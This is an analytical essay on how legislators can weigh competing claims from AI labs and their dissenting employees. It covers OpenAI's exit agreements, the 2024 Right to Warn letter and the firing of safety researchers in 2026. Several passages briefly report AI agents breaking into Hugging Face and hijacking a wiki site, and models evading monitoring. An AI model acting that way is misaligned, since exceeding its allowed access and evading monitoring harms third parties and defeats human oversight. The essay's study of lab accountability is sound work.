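Huang's charge of arrogance is partly reasonable. One pretraining researcher four months into the job could not have seen most of Anthropic's safety work, let alone other labs'. Executives see more of it, but often through summaries that their subordinates have an interest in making favorable.

Knowing how to train a model also does not qualify someone in law or economics. In August 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged California's governor to veto the state's AI safety bill. It argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and would deter small firms from using open-source models. The former OpenAI researchers who supported the bill had no special knowledge of these questions.

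Most of their opponents in the debate over Senate Bill 1047 also lacked the relevant expertise, so the expertise objection would exclude most people on both sides. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* lists 228 signers, among them the computer scientists Ion Stoica and Yann LeCun, partners at the venture capital firm a16z, and many startup founders. They predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and investment, which is an economic forecast. Nikolas Ciminelli, an investor at Samsung's venture arm, warned the governor against people who "make their livings by inspiring fear", but venture investors also have a financial interest, since they make their living from technology companies.

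Huang has also argued that if labs insist their products can't be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. This can be read as a challenge to the insiders' sincerity, since people who believed the warnings would presumably stop work. Coxon partly answered this when he told Axios that labs can use what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Staff can think a system is dangerous and still keep building it because they expect someone worse to build it first.

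### What the company cannot say

When a former employee makes an accusation, the lab often can't answer freely. Publishing a personnel file could bring a privacy suit, and describing a test in detail could reveal a security weakness to attackers. US securities law also restricts what a company can say publicly around a share offering, and Anthropic was about to list its shares that autumn.

So a lab's silence is weak evidence of guilt. In the earlier example, a company's failure to deny an accusation raised the legislator's belief in the accusation from 30% to 68%. If legal constraints silence the company in 20% of cases, whether or not it is guilty, its silence raises that belief only to 33%.

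Dissenters reply that the lab partly created this handicap and that they share it. The lab wrote the confidentiality agreements and can waive them, and an engineer bound by one can't publish the test log either. The lab can also give its records to a committee in confidence. Privacy law may explain why the lab won't discuss a dismissal in public, but it rarely stops a company from saying whether it ran a test.

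## The view that only checkable claims should count

People who take this third view think legislators should stop ranking the speakers by honesty and instead ask what record or test would settle each claim, then obtain it. For example, if a lab can show a committee its test log in confidence, the committee can read the log and doesn't have to decide whether the lab or its accuser is more honest. They think claims that no record or test can settle should count for little.

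### Why rivals bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the parties present verifiable information, so the parties can't get away with a lie but can be vague or leave things out.

Suppose a lab planned 20 safety tests, and a committee will order an outside audit if it believes the lab ran fewer than 15. The lab wants to avoid the audit and says, truthfully, that it ran "at least 12". A skeptical committee reasons that a lab that had run 13 would have said so, concludes that the number is exactly 12, and orders the audit. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a similar example, in which a wary supermarket shopper takes "not more than 30% fat"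 to mean exactly 30%. With a committee this skeptical, a lab that ran 18 tests has to say 18, and the committee doesn't need a dissenting employee.

But the committee has to know that the lab knows the number, understand what the lab wants, and always assume the worst. People only partly do this. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, describes an experiment in which sellers often reported selectively and buyers bid skeptically, but not skeptically enough.

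Suppose instead that the committee is naive and takes the midpoint of whatever range a statement leaves open. It then reads "at least 12" as 16, and the lab avoids the audit. Any lab that ran between 10 and 14 tests could avoid it the same way. Suppose also that a dissenter has the log and wants an audit whatever it contains.

| Tests the lab ran | Vague but true statement | Committee's estimate | Decision if nobody adds anything | Who gains by producing the log |
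| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Lab: "at least 12" | 16 | No audit (wrong) | The dissenter |
| 18 | Dissenter: "fewer than 20" | 9.5 | Audit (wrong) | The lab |

Suppose the lab and the dissenter both have the log and can show it, and the committee is about to make the wrong decision. Because the two sides want opposite decisions, one of them would prefer the right one and can bring it about by producing the log. A wrong decision therefore can't last. Milgrom and Roberts conclude from this argument that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

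Counting only checkable claims works even if the dissenter is bitter, the lab is greedy, and neither is honest. Equity and grudges matter only because they make each side want a particular decision.

### What goes wrong at an AI lab

Dissenters usually can't produce the logs that would let others check their claims. Departing employees leave their files behind, and copying them would normally breach a confidentiality agreement, even if the lab no longer bars former employees from criticizing it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says that California protects whistleblowers who take information to the government or raise it inside the company, but not those who take it to the press or private groups. A dissenter who has logs can therefore show them to state investigators much more safely than to a reporter.

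Without the log, either side could be lying when the dissenter says 12 and the lab says 18. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models a dispute like this, in which two informed rivals can misreport but larger lies hurt them more. Each rival sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When their reports conflict, the listener knows that at least one is misreporting and that the truth is probably somewhere in between. The listener will still sometimes decide wrongly.

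*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) presents a later model in which a listener gains from adding a second source with the opposite bias if that source faces a large enough penalty for lying. As the penalty rises, the second source causes fewer mistakes but still restrains the first. A dissenter whose sworn testimony the lab's records could contradict fits this condition much better than an unnamed one in a news story. But the result depends on which equilibrium the players settle into. A skeptical enough listener can learn almost everything from a single biased source, and may do better with that source alone than with two.

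The lab also controls the records. Nolan reports that OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. Outsiders could catch this because it happened on someone else's website. A skipped safety test leaves no trace outside the company, so if the few people who know about it keep quiet, those who would benefit from exposing it can't prove that the lab skipped it.

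The two sides may also want the same thing. Amodei, for instance, mostly agreed with Coxon. Neither man would have much reason to look for good evidence that the models are less dangerous than they both believe, so a committee that heard only those two could miss it. The committee would need a third witness, perhaps an open-source developer whom strict rules would hurt.

Finally, producing proof may be expensive. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied senders who can hide evidence but can't fake it, and who each hold different evidence. They found that if disclosing is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose less. A sender who stays silent to save money leaves the listener with a slightly worse opinion than the evidence deserves. When there is a second sender, the first expects the other's evidence to correct some of that, and so has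 less reason to pay for disclosure. The listener can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, hurts the sender, for example because an auditor or whistleblower may expose it later. The listener then thinks slightly too well of a silent sender. Each sender expects the other sender's evidence to correct that too, so silence is less attractive and both disclose more than they would alone. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

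Disclosure is risky for both sides in the AI disputes, since the lab has trade secrets to protect and the dissenter may face a lawsuit. Inviting one witness from each side therefore may not reveal much. Punishing labs for withholding records and protecting dissenters who give theirs to a committee would probably help more.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Coxon's statement that AI could destroy humanity by 2030 cannot be checked against any log. On a strict version of this view, the New York council should have ignored it, along with any company assurance that the future is safe.

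A legislator who sets aside every prediction of disaster and then does nothing is also relying on an unverified prediction that waiting is safe.

The better reply is to replace the forecast with something checkable. A law could require a lab to stop training a model if outside testers find that it evades monitoring in more than a set share of trials. Legislators could vote for that whether or not they think disaster is likely, though they would still have to argue about the threshold. The council can't check whether Dwyer was right that labs need an extremely strong case for control before they train a model, but it can ask OpenAI for its written case for the model it is training now.

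### Two tests for a layperson

Some forecasts that can't be checked this way will still matter. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how laypeople can reasonably trust one expert over a rival without becoming experts themselves. Two of the tests he proposes in *Experts* (2001) need no technical knowledge, because they concern the experts' interests and track records.

A layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no obvious reason to shade the truth over one who does. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't show that anyone lied, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. AI labs likewise choose which safety results to publish.

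The test rarely gives a clear answer about AI, because both sides usually have something to gain, as Goldman says often happens with rival experts. He also warns that a whole research field may exaggerate its findings to attract money, and that outsiders will struggle to notice. This could be true of the labs and the groups that campaign against them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things before others can check has shown expertise, even to people who don't understand how they do it.

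Getting a precise claim right is better evidence that a person knows the facts than getting a yes-or-no claim right, because it is harder to do by luck. Someone guessing at three yes-or-no questions with even odds has a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right, while a single guess at which one of 20 tests a lab skipped has a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

Goldman notes that a juror can't research the expert witnesses. A committee can, so before a hearing its staff could list every checkable statement that a lab and its critics have made and mark which ones turned out to be true. Most of these statements would be about inside facts, and accuracy about inside facts is limited evidence of accuracy about other things. Someone who accurately described what a manager did with a memo has shown honesty and a good memory, but not an ability to predict what will happen in 2030. Each record also applies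 only to the person or company that made the statements. If Daniel Kokotajlo turns out to have been right about OpenAI, that is little evidence about whether Coxon is right about Anthropic.

### Subpoenas, evaluators and audits

Those who want verification mostly want legislators to use powers they already have. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the new Democratic majorities in Congress gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027. State officials can act too. Around the start of October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity risks from its models.

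A committee that gets the documents before it questions a witness can ask about a particular email, instead of getting mostly prepared answers. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, wanted a similar sequence in a separate inquiry involving Nvidia, saying in November 2026 that lawmakers had to question the FBI before bringing in Jensen Huang and others from the company.

Documents show what a lab wrote down, and outside evaluators can rerun the test. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, verify its safety practices. But such groups depend on the labs for access. METR, for example, could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI let it in for six days. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism.

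An audit is more routine. The auditor works through a fixed list of questions on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained, so a lab that hides a bad result risks being caught. The lab therefore has more to lose by concealing results, which is the condition under which Kartik and colleagues found that additional sources help. But if the lab picks and pays the auditor, the auditor is in much the same position as a researcher whose study is sponsored by a drug company. Legislators who take Goldman's figures seriously should want someone else to choose the auditor, even if the labs pay.

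### Someone has to say where to look

The main objection to this view is that investigators can verify only what they know to ask about. A subpoena has to describe the documents to be produced. If a committee requests "all records about safety", the lab can send two million pages. If nobody on the committee has heard of a particular test, somebody has to tell them about it before they can request the results. The skeptical committee in the example already knew that there were 20 tests to ask about.

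Suppose a lab has 200 test records, 4 of them for tests that it never really ran, and a committee's staff have time to examine 5. If they choose at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding even one of the four. Now suppose a former tester names one test. Even if such tips are wrong half the time, checking that single record gives the staff a 50% chance of finding a problem, against 2% for a record picked at random. (These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large for any lab with many tests and few bad ones.)

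Few legislators would have thought to ask what had happened to 25 pages of proposed language for Google's Pentagon contract before Alex Turner described them in his testimony. A committee could then request the pages and check his account without having to trust him.

People who prefer verification can accept this. They would treat the insider's claim as a lead to check against records, just as police follow up an anonymous tip without expecting a jury to convict on it. But a committee with forty tips and time for five will reasonably start with people who were in a position to know, were specific, and have been right before. Credibility still matters, but misjudging it at this stage leads to a wasted document request rather than a bad law.

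## Does dissent cost the speaker anything? Exit agreements and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticized it risked losing equity they had already earned. Those who had signed the company's exit agreement couldn't disclose that risk because they had also promised to keep the agreement secret.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Piper (2024), in the 17 May Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. Signers promised never to criticize the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

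Technology companies often ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticize the company, but seldom threaten vested equity to get them. The engineer in the earlier example, who quits after eighteen months, gives up $2.5 million of unvested units and keeps $1.5 million. At OpenAI, that engineer would have had to sign or risk losing the $1.5 million too. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI offered to let people keep what they already had. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

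That comment comes from Vox's second report, five days later, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) if they wanted to keep their vested units, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven days. Another representative told someone who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".

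One former employee declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units but told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the sales a private company arranges for its shareholders. He would still have owned the units but might have been unable to sell them for years.

Former employees differed in how much they feared losing their equity. Jacob Hilton, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote that he had accepted the agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder. Another former employee also signed the agreement but was "pretty sure" that losing the equity had never crossed their mind, according to a statement published with *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about which former staff were still under the agreement.

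### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies and campaigns for better protection for them.)

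Even after he refused, the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied. He said he wanted to be able to criticize the company in the future, and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". He paid for the option to speak before he had settled on an accusation. This is strong evidence that he wasn't acting for money, but weaker evidence for any particular claim he made afterwards.

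He may not have lost the equity. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's article, and soon wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. But the strength of a costly signal depends on what the speaker expects to lose when making the choice, and in April he expected to lose nearly everything he had. A departing employee who refuses to sign now, knowing that OpenAI backed down in 2024, takes a smaller risk.

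### What Sam Altman said he knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but it had plainly threatened to, and it didn't mention that in its statement.

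On 18 May Altman wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that it should never have been there, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that it dated back to 2019.

The leaked papers made both statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. On 10 April 2023, Altman signed the incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity. Those documents included the same condition, and also let OpenAI reduce a fired employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who could sell in a tender offer. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't answer directly.

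Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clauses, but it doesn't prove that he read them, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. The public had to weigh that signature against his own account of what he knew. Todor Markov, a former employee, later accused him in a court declaration of lying to staff about this. The dissenters were right about what the papers contained, and Altman conceded the main point a day after Piper's article.

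On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this covered "a majority" of past employees. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and says only five have publicly confirmed their release.

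Some of that gap may have a mundane explanation. One former employee wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the release let them criticize the company but apparently didn't lift their promise to keep the agreement secret. They therefore couldn't say OpenAI had released them without revealing that the agreement existed. They emailed human resources for permission to discuss it, and got it.

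### The securities complaint and the questions from Congress

An SEC rule under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act forbids companies, including private ones, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said that his law firm had filed a complaint under this law for one or more current or former OpenAI employees. On 1 July he followed up with a letter urging the SEC's chair to investigate. He called OpenAI's agreements "clear violations" of the Act.

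A U.S. Senate (2024) letter, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent to Altman in August, quotes the specific charges. The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. (The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of large fines, so these complainants stood to gain if they won. That matters less than usual because they gave the SEC the agreements themselves.)

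OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Even if both points were true, they would not answer the complaint, which concerned contracts that people had signed earlier. Warren and Trahan asked which document governed if the employee handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. Correcting the wording might not prevent a sanction either. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct it. AIWI says that nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint.

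In July, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove other provisions that could punish critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity". Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce the agreements, except for mutual ones, NDTV reported. On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address the senators' request about selling it. OpenAI had told Vox in May that former employees had historically been able to sell wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, but it did not promise this.

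Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of defending whistleblowers, wrote to OpenAI on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and what OpenAI had decided each time. If staff needed consent, OpenAI should have had records of their requests, although frightened employees might never have asked. Grassley's staff had already requested documents twice in July, and OpenAI had not supplied them by the time of his letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

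### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, and he and the company disagree about why. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a warning for it. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. The supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said the company told him that, if not for the memo, he would have been warned rather than fired.

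OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

OpenAI did not deny that he had raised security concerns, and he did not deny sharing a document outside the company. The two accounts differ on which of these got him fired, and the notes of the dismissal meeting might show which it was. The five senators asked OpenAI in July whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity, and Kwon's reply did not answer the question.

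Whichever account is right, the lesson for other employees was discouraging. Labs treat almost everything about their models as confidential, so a researcher who consults outsiders about safety often breaks a rule. OpenAI gave a similar reason for firing three more safety researchers in 2026.

### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements. The thirteen signers argued that labs had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, that the labs' governance arrangements could not overcome this, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

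The Right to Warn signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law would not help them because it covers illegal conduct. Suppose a lab found in 2024 that its new model gave useful advice on making a pathogen, and released it anyway. No federal statute required the lab to hold the model back, so an employee who reported the release would have had no obvious violation to allege. In the SEC complaint filed around the same time, whistleblowers had a clear case under securities rules against the contracts that silenced staff, but those rules offered no comparable case about dangerous models.

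| Signers | Named | Anonymous | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently at OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Currently at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only person who signed by name while working at a lab. AIWI reports that he still leads a research team at DeepMind, so signing evidently didn't end his career there. Some named signers had more recent knowledge of their labs than others. William Saunders had left OpenAI in February 2024, while Daniel Ziegler, who helped organize the letter, had left in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

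The signers asked the labs to accept four principles.

The Right to Warn letter first asked labs to commit not to make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risk, and not to retaliate against critics through their vested equity. OpenAI had just conceded much of this, but the letter's wording would also rule out excluding critics from tender offers.

Under the second principle, current and former employees would get a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization. Users of an ordinary hotline generally have to trust any promise of anonymity. The independent organization mattered because no American regulator in 2024 had the job of judging whether a lab's safety tests were good enough.

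The letter's third request was that labs support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. That condition is hard to apply because a test result showing that a model can evade monitoring is evidence of risk, but a lab could also call it a trade secret.

Under the letter's fourth and most far-reaching principle, labs would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that staff should never release more than they needed to, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public. A company lawyer would object that this lets an employee who is angry about losing an argument decide whether the process has failed. The signers could reply that under existing contracts the company decided,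 even though the complaint was about the company.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The criticism is fair, even though confidentiality agreements explain part of the vagueness. The letter's only inside facts concern the agreements and the fear of retaliation, and Vox had already documented the agreements. Most of the rest is judgement about what labs should allow.

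Lawmakers sometimes read more into the letter than it contains. Warren and Trahan quoted the signers as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but the phrase isn't in the letter. It closely matches what Kokotajlo had said about his own resignation, so the two legislators attributed one man's view to all the signers.

### What the labs did in response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to its anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI says it opened in April 2024, before the letter. In October 2024, OpenAI published the policy behind the hotline. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* lists managers, human resources, the legal team and the Integrity Line as places to report, and the company says staff may also go to government agencies. These channels meet part of the letter's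 second principle, but they don't include an independent organization, and the list might not reassure a former employee worried about the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called the policy quite general and short on specific guarantees.

OpenAI expanded its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) in January 2026, and the policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the revision, so it is partly evaluating its own suggestions, though it has warned that the protections against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding.

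Google did not respond to reporters' requests for comment on the letter, although both DeepMind signers had put their names to it.

Nobody then employed at Anthropic signed the letter, but Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones, and that people who had signed them were free to say so. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI (2025) points out that the reporting policy doesn't cover other misconduct or violations of law. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) adds that Anthropic gave more detail in a survey, including on protection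 for people who report outside the company.

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also scores labs on whether they have made clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. According to AIWI, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. A zero means the lab has disclosed no such protection, though it may have one in private. California has since written some protection into law.

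### What the price of speaking does to silence

Speaking out carried financial risk, much more for some than for others. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The former OpenAI staff who signed the letter in June risked less because the company had by then promised not to take away their vested equity. The four current OpenAI employees who signed could still lose their jobs and unvested units, but they reduced that risk by withholding their names.

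OpenAI's exit agreement made criticism equally expensive whether it was true or false. A critic's willingness to pay is therefore better evidence that they were sincere than that they were right, as it was with Coxon's equity.

The agreement had a larger effect on how to interpret the silence of people who left. Suppose that 10% of leavers from a careless lab would criticize it in public if they were free to, against 2% from a careful lab, and that a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular lab is careless. If twenty people leave, all free to speak, the chance that none of them criticizes the lab is 12% if it is careless and 67% if it is careful. Their silence should therefore lower the legislator's estimate that the lab is careless from 30% to 7%.

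Now suppose that an exit agreement silences 95% of would-be critics at either kind of lab. The chance that all twenty leavers stay silent is then almost the same at both (90% and 98%), so the legislator's estimate should fall only to 28%. (All these rates are invented.) The secrecy clause made the silence more misleading, because legislators who didn't know about the agreement would have done the first calculation instead of the second.

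When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, almost no former employee was publicly contradicting him. Their silence was very weak evidence that they were happy with the company, though many may have been. A senator could still reasonably have found it reassuring.

Legislators can infer somewhat more from silence at OpenAI since May 2024, though confidentiality terms, unvested equity and the need to sell shares through the company still gave people reasons to keep quiet. They can infer less from silence at labs whose terms nobody outside has seen. Nobody from Meta or xAI signed the letter, but neither lab has publicly promised that its agreements leave staff free to report safety problems, so the missing signatures are poor evidence that their employees had nothing to warn about.

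## Does dissent still carry a cost? Dismissals, equity and whistleblower law in 2025 and 2026

By late 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had given up most of the agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing them. But critics who still work at a lab can lose their jobs, along with any unvested equity. Three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a lab has fired someone for dissenting.

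### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety teams, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack. According to KJZZ's description of the three researchers' letter, Wang coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand lab employees had used the word in their July letter.

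An OpenAI spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. Nolan noted that Bloomberg had reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but OpenAI didn't say what the three had shared or with whom.

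The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that he had learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

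Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

The three said in their joint letter that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI architectures that are harder to monitor. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to keep its models monitorable.

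OpenAI responded the next day with a statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, citing "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the researchers about monitorability and outside evaluators. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that these violations went beyond their work with an evaluator. The two sides therefore agreed on most of the letter's policy judgements but disagreed about facts inside the company.

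### What outsiders can establish

By the researchers' own accounts, Korbak communicated with METR, Balesni shared some material outside the company after removing what he considered sensitive, and Wang opened at least one email that she wasn't meant to see. Outsiders don't know what the material contained or whether anyone with authority had approved sharing it.

Records could settle much of this. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a ticket, and if she told an executive about the email, as the letter claims, there should be a message. OpenAI holds nearly all of these records. METR has its own copy of whatever Korbak sent it but declined to comment to NPR. It depends on OpenAI for future access, so its silence is weak evidence of who is right.

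Privacy law can't explain why OpenAI would withhold its reasons from the people it fired. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't. If he was right, OpenAI's vagueness should make outsiders only somewhat more suspicious, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to put as little as possible in writing even when its case is good.

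Motive is harder to establish than conduct. The records might show that Balesni broke a rule without showing whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken colleague for the same thing. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated others who broke the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 employees broke it in a year, 10 of whom had criticized the company's safety work, and OpenAI fired four of the 40, including three critics. If it had chosen the four at random, the chance of firing at least three critics would be only about 4%. OpenAI could still reply that the critics had shared more sensitive material.

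*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an earlier case at OpenAI, which fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that almost nobody in that position can prove retaliation.

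With Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, that makes five people OpenAI fired after they raised safety concerns, each time citing a reason other than those concerns. The number is weaker evidence of retaliation than it appears, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. A company that fires safety researchers for ordinary misconduct will therefore often fire people who have raised concerns. To judge the pattern, a committee would need to know how many employees who raised concerns still work there and how their careers have gone.

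The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from outside evaluators. By 19 November the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was preparing a post on OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI evidently hadn't abandoned outside evaluation, though "somewhat" suggests that the evaluators' access is limited.

None of the three appears to have sued by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about the merits of their claims, since California generally allows three years to sue over retaliation and a dispute may go to private arbitration. Texas congressman Greg Casar promised to demand transparency from OpenAI, and twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. The official inquiries into OpenAI that were public by early October, one by California's attorney general and one by the Federal Trade Commission, concerned cybersecurity and safety,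 not the dismissals.

### Coxon's equity and Anthropic's listing

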